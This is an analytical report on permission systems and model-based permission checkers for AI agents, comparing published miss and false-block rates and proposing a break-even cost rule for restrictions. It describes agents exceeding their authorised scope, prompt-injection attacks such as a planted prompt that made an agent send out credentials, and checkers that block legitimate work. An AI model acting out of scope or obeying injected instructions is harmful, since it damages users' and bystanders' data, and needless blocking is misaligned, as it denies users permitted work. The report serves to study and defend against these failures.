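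Suppose a user lets an agent read their calendar to arrange a dentist's appointment. The assistant could turn this into a rule for that appointment, for all medical bookings or for any use of the calendar. The widest rule would spare the user the most prompts, but it would also let a shopping tool find out when they are away from home. Ask-on-first-use also applies one answer to later requests, but the phone's designers decided in advance which ones. When a model decides this instead, the user may not realise how much they have agreed to.

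Waiting for several approvals before proposing a rule would be safer if people meant those approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect only fatigue, not a stable preference. If someone stops reading and approves 50 prompts in a row, a system that learns from those approvals will become more permissive just when the user is least attentive. Asking the user to confirm a proposed rule helps only if they read that request more carefully than the prompts that led to it.

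Brigham and colleagues found that no assistant did best in every setting, that user input could greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that designers have to allow for user fatigue. Simulated users let them compare many designs cheaply under the same behavioural assumptions. But *PrivacySIM* shows that models predict individual people poorly, so a design that works for simulated users still needs to be tested with real ones.

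### Which designs exist and what they lack

Researchers have built many other ways of setting permissions for agents. Michael and Roesner classified 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026. One system, AC4A, appears twice in this count because it offers two methods:

| How users set the rules | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| In ordinary language | 6 |
| From fixed choices, such as "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
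| They don't; a model predicts the rules from the task or context | 5 |
| With labels for secrecy or trust | 3 |
| As structured rules or program code | 3 |

Michael and Roesner checked the systems they reviewed for three qualities. Twelve systems required little effort from the user, and 11 expressed rules in a formal language, which leaves less room for ambiguity. Twelve had deterministic enforcement, where ordinary code or the user, not a model, determines whether an action breaks a rule. They conclude that no system fully achieves all three.

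That conclusion is less clear-cut than it appears, because the review lists one system, FORGE, in all three groups. FORGE's users write rules in ordinary language, a model translates them into formal rules, and ordinary code enforces those. The translation could still misstate what the user meant, and none of the 21 systems has a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

The gap is firmer if users must also be able to change their minds. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and FORGE isn't one of them. IronCurtain, an open-source assistant, is one of the six and combines plain-language rules with deterministic enforcement, but it doesn't express the rules formally, so no system in the review has all four qualities. Two other systems learn from users' decisions but give users no way to undo what the system has learned, which is a serious flaw if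 a decision was a careless click.

The five commercial agents in the review mostly lacked the three qualities, though they generally let users change permissions over time. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception. When Michael and Roesner tested it in May and June 2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. A new session started without the permission, but an old one still had it when reopened. Codex let users turn off its automatic reviewer at any time, but only for all tools at once.

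Users could catch some mistakes by inspecting a rule before it takes effect. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which a user can write a request, such as access to the calendar for July. A model converts the request into a formal permission, which the user can check and edit before adding it. If the system later denies an action, it shows which permission is missing. Withdrawing access can be harder, because two permissions may cover the same data, and removing one leaves the agent with access through the other. Users have to find such overlaps themselves.

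## Testing permission checkers that decide for the user

Yan's participants mostly chose "ask" when they could have decided in advance, so someone still had to answer the permission requests. A permission checker answers them for the user. Published miss rates for checkers range from 0.7% to 93%, and much of that variation comes from how clearly the user's request defined what the agent was allowed to do.

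### What a checker reads and what happens after a block

Claude Code's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results, and it also removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the checker to allow an action. Anthropic tried other inputs first. Adding the agent's messages and tool results made the checker worse at catching overreach. When the checker saw only tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

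The checker works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the model gets the same input again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026:

| | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
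|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only the actions that the first would have blocked, so it can reduce false blocks but cannot catch overreach that the first stage missed. Here it removed about 810 of 850 false blocks and let through roughly five more of the 52 cases of overreach than the first stage alone.

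The Codex checker gets more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it reads tool outputs and the agent's messages to the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks to find missing information.

After a block, Codex and Claude Code both give the agent the reason and tell it to find a safer approach instead of another route to the same result. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A Codex user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the checker reviews the retry too. In Claude Code, the user can retry a blocked action with manual approval. If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

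### Why the published error rates differ

For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the checker missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach and 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is only a rough false-block rate, because some of the requests users approved should have been blocked.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a far higher miss rate for Claude Code, which let through 81.0% of out-of-scope actions. The test used AmPermBench, a set of 128 operations tasks the researchers built in which the user's goal is clear but the request leaves open which objects the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable.

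Part of the gap arises because 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the checker. Claude Code automatically allows edits inside the project folder. The published percentages work out to 142 out-of-scope actions, of which 51 skipped the checker, 64 got its approval and 27 were blocked. The checker therefore still approved 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it judged.

The rest comes mainly from the choice of actions. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 17% could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise a force push.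 AmPermBench consists entirely of requests with this kind of ambiguity, and Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different workload and doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The checker caught 89% of planted commands, which fits the same pattern because those commands were clearly dangerous.

The checker also blocked a larger share of authorised actions on AmPermBench (31.9%) than on Anthropic's real traffic (0.4%). On AmPermBench, it blocked slightly fewer of the out-of-scope actions it judged (29.7%) than of the authorised ones, so a block on these tasks was not evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority.

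The number of blocks doesn't show whether they were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block and calls this evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a checker that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions would also block something in about 10% of sessions if sessions averaged 26 reviewed actions, all of them harmless.

### The same tasks in three products

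Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why checkers do so badly on AmPermBench. They ran recent versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on its 128 tasks. In these tasks, an agent is told to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old experiment files or old branches. Each task has a reference answer that defines which objects the agent may change. Yang and colleagues labelled an action as authorised if all its targets were in that set and as out of scope otherwise. They say the original AmPermBench study relied on labels from a language model.

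They started every task in a fresh container and recorded each action sent to the checker, along with the decision:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checkers was reliably more likely to block out-of-scope actions than authorised ones. Readers can't use the table to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions.

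Only one of 96 requests that named their target led an agent to act out of scope. When the request gave a range of tickets and didn't say "my", the share that did so was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar problem in a separate set of underspecified operations tasks, where 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

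A stronger checker model did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues re-sent the recorded requests to a more capable model from each vendor. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model had refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions from prompt-injection tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

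*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even clearer case of failed reviews that looked like good protection. The researchers gave checkers the same operation with and without valid permission. One configuration allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it correctly denied only 22 and produced no usable decision for the other 58. It completed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced the model to answer in a valid format, it still allowed no forbidden operations and completed 71 permitted ones. Evaluators should therefore record failed reviews separately from denials.

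Adding a second checker can also do more harm than good. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 requests with explicit policies, and the best model wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. Requiring a second model to agree to each approval removed the wrong approval, but the second model vetoed 171 permitted requests.

### Adding the missing rule

Yang and colleagues then looked at what a checker would have needed to know to block each out-of-scope action. For 132 of the 143, the rule that made the action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool output. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Even a checker that knew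 who owned the files would have had no stated reason to block the deletion.

The researchers next added one statement of scope to each request. For a file-deletion task, it might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the authentication component. It gives conditions and doesn't list the permitted files. The checkers then judged the same recorded actions again, with nothing actually running:

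| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original figures differ from those in the first table because models don't always make the same decision twice. The range for Codex comes from two runs, and its drop in false blocks could be due to chance.

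Both error rates fell because the added statement let the checker distinguish actions that had looked alike. Without the ownership rule, a stricter checker can protect the colleague's files only by also blocking the deletion of the user's own. The rule lets it block only the deletion of the colleague's files. On d′, the measure used for human reviewers, all three checkers rose from slightly below zero, which is no better than guessing, to between about 2.5 and 3.5. A clearer grant of permission can therefore improve both protection and usefulness, which changing a checker's strictness can't do.

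*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found the same pattern with a different kind of rule. Beno, who works for a company that sells approval software, tested short definitions of risky actions, such as permanently deleting data, then added examples of what did and didn't count. With the examples, all 23 models caught more risky actions, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Three strong models did about as well when the same boundaries were written as ordinary paragraphs, so the added information probably mattered more than the format. Language models wrote and labelled the test cases, and real actions may be less clear-cut.

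### What still goes wrong when the rule is clear

A checker also has to identify which object a command affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the output of an earlier query. Claude Code's checker doesn't read such outputs. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through the same checking procedure with and without them. Under the original requests, adding the outputs didn't help, and misses went from 58% to 62%. When the scope was stated, misses fell from 9% to 2% with the outputs. For job cancellations alone, they fell from 60% to 4%.

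This may partly explain why Anthropic saw no benefit from showing its checker more information. Information about who owns a job is useful only if the checker also treats ownership as relevant. But tool outputs can contain hostile text, and Yang and colleagues didn't test attacks on the checker. Anthropic has since compromised by giving its checker selected facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work.

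Codex also approved some actions that its checker had rated low on authorisation. The checker rates both authorisation and risk. In the second run with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. OpenAI designed the checker to stop serious harm, so some of these approvals may be consistent with its purpose, but they are still misses for a user who wants the agent to stay within the task.

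The scope statement had an even larger effect on the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks in each product with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. In the original runs, 13 tasks in Claude Code, 54 in Codex and 24 in Qwen Code ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% in Claude Code and from 34% to 99% in Codex. In Qwen Code it rose only from 21% to 49%, partly because the agent kept trying to write to a memory file and the product denied those writes.

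The wording of a benchmark's requests is very important. When Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, removed the statement of what the user had authorised from otherwise identical tasks, Claude Code's rate of overreach rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They argue that an agent given such a statement no longer has to infer the limits. Evaluators should run both versions to measure how well the product follows a stated limit and how it behaves when the user leaves the limit out.

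Real users also have to write their scope statements without a reference answer. Yang and colleagues derived theirs from the rules that determined the labels, so every statement was correct and complete. Yan's participants blocked less overreach with their own rules than with a prompt for every action, which is a reason to doubt that users would write equally good statements. A direct test would have users describe the scope before the task starts, pass their words to the checker unchanged, and compare the errors with those under the reference statements.

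### Judging a command by its effects

A checker with an exact description of the user's limits may still approve a harmful command, because a command's effects depend on the project's code and files. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of development requests that can cause a specific harm if the agent carries them out carelessly.

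| Setup | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Code with review of observed effects | 10.0% | 45.5% |

Auto mode had about five fewer harmful outcomes per 100 tasks than runs without approval, but also 13 fewer safe completions. The runs without approval used a different harness, so these differences can't be attributed to the checker alone. Auto mode also used an OpenAI model as its checker, so the figures may not apply to the product as Anthropic ships it.

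The two Claude Code setups can be compared more directly, since both used the same agent and checker model. In the last setup, the system saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command with the network off and gives the checker a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the checker blocks the command, the system restores the snapshot. Harm fell by almost five points, and safe completions rose slightly. The method works only for effects that the system can undo, so the network has to be off.

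### Outside tests from August 2026

When Anthropic made its checker the default, it published results from two outside companies. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the checker, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. On these unseen attacks, the checker caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. This is good evidence that the checker also improved on attacks Anthropic hadn't studied. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this figure includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the checker, so the rate on new attacks may be somewhat higher.

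Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without the checker, so the result is mostly evidence about the models rather than the checker. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, though the sandbox may account for part of that difference because full access turns it off.

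None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they covered only 72 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one observation, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how well the newer models would resist an attacker who adapted to them. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

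### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to measuring actual harm. Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. "Serious" meant at least seven on a ten-point scale, where deleting rows from a production database scores seven. The rate was lower with the checker at every severity level Anthropic tested. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

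These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 sessions with manual approval and three in 1,000 with the checker. Then 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions would be flagged and involve serious unrequested harm, compared with 7.2 of every 100,000 checker sessions, and manual approval would look safer. The ranking reverses whenever checker sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

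The meaning of the two percentages depends on what triggers a flag, which Anthropic doesn't say. If the systems flag dangerous actions the agent attempts, whether or not they are carried out, the percentages roughly compare how often each kind of review fails. If the systems mainly flag completed harm, or flag long sessions more often, the comparison is little evidence about the reviewers. The checker was also optional at the time, so its users had chosen it.

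The figures therefore support only the conclusion that serious unrequested harm was less common with the checker among the flagged sessions Anthropic examined. To estimate the risk per session, Anthropic would have to publish the number of sessions and flags under each mode and grade a random sample of unflagged sessions for harm that its safety systems missed.

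## Deciding whether a restriction is worth its cost

Utility and attack success rates help operators decide which restrictions to leave on an agent. The decision also depends on how often attacks occur, how much damage a successful attack does, and how valuable the work is that the restrictions prevent.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent does many similar tasks. Let *p* be the chance that a task contains an attack, and *A* the amount by which a restriction lowers the attack success rate. *H* is the harm from a successful attack, *U* is the fall in utility, and *V* is the value of a completed task. On average, the restriction prevents harm worth *p* × *A* × *H* per task and loses work worth *U* × *V*. It pays if

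*p* × *A* × *H* > *U* × *V*, which is the same as *H* ÷ *V* > *U* ÷ (*p* × *A*).

The restriction is worthwhile when the harm from a successful attack, divided by the value of a task, exceeds the break-even point, *U* ÷ (*p* × *A*).

In the on/off tests by Zhu and colleagues, network isolation lowered utility by 24.5 points and attack success by 56.3. At one attack per 1,000 tasks, isolation is worth using if a successful attack costs more than about 436 times the value of a task (0.2455 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5625)). For a $50 task, that is about $22,000. A command allowlist lowered utility by only 1.5 points and attack success by 48.1, so its threshold is about 32 times the value of a task, or $1,600.

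| Restriction | One attack per 100 tasks | One per 1,000 | One per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 3 | 32 | 315 |
| Model reviews permission requests | 28 | 276 | 2,760 |
| Network isolation | 44 | 436 | 4,360 |
| Read-only mode | 453 | 4,530 | 45,300 |

The rows come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which restriction is most worthwhile. Within a row, the break-even point rises tenfold when attacks are ten times rarer. The benchmark can't provide the attack rate, because every trial contained an attack.

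An operator who doesn't know the attack rate can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a restriction. If a task is worth $50 and a successful attack costs $100,000, isolation is justified when more than about one task in 4,600 contains an attack, and the allowlist is justified above one in 63,000. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) includes a similar check for agents that defend a simulated network, where every defensive action makes the network less available. Against one attacker, attacks would have to do roughly 30% more damage before any of the agents was better than doing nothing, while against another, one of the agents would still be worth using if attacks did 30% less damage.

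### How far the assumptions move the answer

The calculation treats the share of checks passed as the share of a task's value delivered, which may be badly wrong. Under isolation, the agents failed almost every check that needed the network, so they left nearly every task incomplete. The break-even point could be as high as 1,800 if an incomplete task is worth nothing, but it falls to about 36 if the user can finish the missing step for 2% of the task's value.

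The calculation also treats every positive attack check as equally harmful. In the isolation tasks, an attack could cause an unauthorised connection or send out planted data, and these would rarely do the same damage in real life. An operator should count the effects separately if one would do more damage than the other. An operator should also count overreach and honest mistakes separately, because a restriction may prevent them but the benchmark's attack checks leave them out.

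Evaluators should measure utility on runs without attacks, since most real tasks contain none. Otherwise a command denylist, which raised utility in the benchmark by blocking attacks, would seem worthwhile however little harm it prevented. The utility lost through isolation is more likely to carry over to ordinary tasks, because the downloads it blocks fail whether or not there is an attack.

Even within the benchmark, the break-even point for isolation ranges from 282 in Claude Code to 1,018 in gptme. With only two tasks, the margin of error on lost utility is so wide that the break-even point could be anywhere from zero to nearly 1,000. If only 5% of a team's checks depended on the network, and isolation stopped attacks equally well, the break-even point would be about 80.

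A different model can change the result far more. In the test that Anthropic commissioned, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time without a checker. A restriction that stopped all of those attacks but lowered utility by 24.5 points would have a break-even point of about 270,000. However, Anthropic reports that the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 rose from about 0.1% on a single attempt to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. At 5.5%, the break-even point would be about 4,500.

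Restrictions also use resources such as computing and the user's time, which the rule should count along with lost work. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the allowlist increased the agents' input from 35 million tokens to 79 million over 120 trials, mostly because of Claude Code. If a million tokens cost $1, the extra input would cost about 37 cents per task. For a $50 task, that would raise the allowlist's break-even point from 32 to about 47.

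An operator should also compare a restriction with the best alternative, which may be a different restriction. *RATION* (2026) presents a system that controls an agent's access according to estimated risk. On the DTap benchmark, the system cut attack success from 38.7% to 16.5% and raised utility under attack from 65.7% to 69.1%. A filter that limited the agent's tools lowered utility to 27.3%. Even if that filter stopped every attack, its break-even point would be about 990 compared with no defence and about 2,500 compared with RATION, which leaves fewer attacks to stop.

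### Harm that an average leaves out

The break-even rule uses the average harm per successful attack, and a few extreme cases can determine that average. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks cost $1,000 each and one costs $50 million. The average is about $51,000, so isolation is worth its cost for $50 tasks if one task in 1,000 is successfully attacked. But a record of 100 past attacks has about a 90% chance of including no $50 million attack. An operator relying on a record without one would estimate the harm at $1,000 and turn isolation off. A company that would go bankrupt from a $50 million loss also has good reason to pay more for protection than the average implies.

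Wrongly permitting an irreversible action is usually worse than wrongly blocking it. If a harness wrongly blocks a deletion, the user can usually allow it later and lose only some time, whereas wrongly permitting one destroys the data for good if there is no backup. Counting every blocked task as a total loss therefore overstates the cost of a restriction. If a block only delays a $50 task, and the delay costs $5, the attack cost at which isolation becomes worthwhile falls from about $22,000 to about $2,200.

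Anthropic graded harm in its flagged sessions on a scale from zero, for a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, to ten, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. An evaluator could estimate the attack rate and a restriction's effect separately for each level. A restriction that prevents many overwritten scratch files but no leaks would then look much less valuable than it does when judged by overall attack success rate.

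Some of the harm falls on people who never gave the agent any permissions, such as a colleague whose job it cancels or a customer whose data it leaks. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, cases in 2026 in which agents went beyond their test environments have increased calls for greater oversight. Isolating the agent has a net benefit across everyone affected once the total harm exceeds 436 times the value of a task, but an operator who bears only 10% of the harm has a financial reason to isolate it only above 4,360 times. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a company that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. In this model, harm to outsiders widens the range of conditions in which the company should limit deployment for the good of society.

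Liability can make operators pay for some of this harm. The Learned Hand formula, which US courts use to judge negligence, closely resembles the break-even rule. Htin explains in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. For an agent, the burden is the work lost to the restriction, and the probability is the amount by which the restriction would reduce the chance of harm. Htin notes that reasonable precautions are hard to define when even developers can't explain a model's failure, and therefore proposes that companies report major failures and near misses to a central database. These reports would also help operators estimate attack rates.

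### Hard boundaries, checkers and human approval

Anthropic argues for limiting what an agent can access before trying to influence what it does. Its best evidence comes from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had supplied the instruction, a checker that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the network connection or access to the credentials file would have stopped the theft regardless of who wrote the prompt.

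A hard boundary also limits the worst case, which matters most when nobody can estimate the probability of extreme harm, and it doesn't depend on the user's expertise. Anthropic ran the first version of Cowork, its agent for general office work, inside a virtual machine because it didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands.

A boundary can block useful work and still leave gaps. Cowork had to reach Anthropic's own servers, and an attacker used a malicious file to upload a user's documents over that connection to the attacker's account. Anthropic then had to add a check on whose credentials each request carried. Zhang and colleagues add that people tend to disable protections that are too burdensome.

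The case for making checkers the default depends on what people would do without them. Anthropic says a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who bypasses all checks but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Suppose careful reviewers miss 5% of harmful actions and everyone else bypasses checks. Moving both groups to the checker would reduce harm overall if more than about 13% of harmful actions occurred in sessions without checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with checks bypassed, which is a strong argument for the default, though nobody has published what share of harmful actions occurred in those sessions.

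A checker cannot stop every attack and allow every legitimate request if it lacks the information to tell them apart. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves this. If an attack and a legitimate request look identical to a checker, it has to allow both with the same probability, so the share of attacks it misses and the share of legitimate requests it blocks always add up to 100%. For example, if it allows them 30% of the time, it misses 30% of the attacks and blocks 70% of the legitimate requests.

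The operator can still choose which error to accept. If *q* is the chance that such a request is an attack, the expected loss is *q* × *H* from allowing it and (1 − *q*) × *V* from blocking it, where *V* is now the value of the action. Blocking is better if *q* exceeds *V* ÷ (*V* + *H*). When the harm is 1,000 times the value of the action, blocking is better for any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack, even though nearly all of those blocks may be mistakes.

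The main reason to keep human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions is that people know whether they wanted an action, which can sometimes make them better judges of it, even though they catch few dangerous commands among many routine prompts. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, approving all of them takes nearly three hours. If 0.8% are irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated on its public API, approving only those takes 80 seconds. The harness still has to identify the irreversible actions, and an action that looks reversible can do lasting damage if it exposes a secret.

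Some lawmakers want to require human oversight. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and California's SB 833 would have required it for AI that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure. As of July 2025, the California bill would have made a person monitor the system in real time and approve each action before it ran (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The bill's author argued that agencies had no common approach to oversight, which made safety practices inconsistent. The committee added that AI systems sometimes pursue goals in unexpected ways or evade human control, which could be catastrophic in infrastructure. A legal requirement is easiest to justify where the public would bear most of the harm, since the operator would leave much of that harm out of its own calculation.

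The bill allowed periodic review instead of prior approval if prior approval would substantially disrupt the system. That test covers only the disruption that approval would cause. An agency could drop prior approval for a fast system that controls a dam, even though a mistake there could do far more damage than the delay.

Anthropic opposes rules that require people to approve every action, saying such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. On its API, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones, partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic sells these agents, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the evidence on habituation supports its objection to blanket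 approval. Its argument is much weaker for irreversible actions, because stepping in afterwards can't undo them. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Htin supports human oversight but argues that current laws require a person to be present without ensuring that they can do the job. That person may then take the blame for a badly designed system. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin would require companies to train people on how the system fails and, in some uses, to have them record their own reasoning before they see the machine's answer. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, argues that approvers also need information that doesn't come from the agent. For example, the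 harness could list the affected files for someone approving a deletion.

An operator can combine these positions by blocking whatever the task never needs, letting a checker handle routine actions inside that boundary, and asking a person about the few actions that nobody could undo. Claude Code's checker, for example, is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The harder disagreement is over who should decide which actions require human approval. Operators are poorly placed to decide this alone when other people bear the harm.

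### What a credible report must state

Shahriar and colleagues found that the largest group of agent-defence studies discusses costs only qualitatively or theoretically. They also warn against ranking defences that researchers tested on different workloads. A reader can apply a result to another setting only if the report includes enough detail to redo the break-even calculation:

| Item | What to state |
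|---|---|
| Baseline | Results for the same tasks with the restriction off and with the best alternative |
| Tasks | Where they came from, how many need the restricted resource, and results with and without attacks |
| Versions | The model, harness and checker, with their settings and proof that the restriction was active |
| Errors | Counts of misses and false blocks, with failed reviews listed separately |
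| Burden | Prompts, intervention time, waiting time and computing cost per task |
| Real use | How many people keep the restriction on, and how much risky work happens with it off |
| Harm | The assumed attack rate, the worst plausible loss and who would bear it |
| Next test | The date or change that will trigger a new measurement |

Version numbers matter because results go out of date quickly. The prompt-injection test that Anthropic published in August used Claude Code 2.1.205, the latest version on 17 July. By 28 September, users had version 2.1.283 or later. Zhu and colleagues recommend repeating tests after any change to permission settings or to how the harness routes tool calls. A new model or checker is an equally good reason to repeat them.

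The break-even point can also help the operator decide when to measure again. Suppose isolation is worthwhile when attacks occur more often than once in 4,600 tasks. If the operator estimates one attack in 5,000 tasks, a small change could reverse the decision, so the operator should measure again soon. If the estimate is one in 100, even a large error would not change the decision, and the next test can wait until the model, the harness or the work changes.
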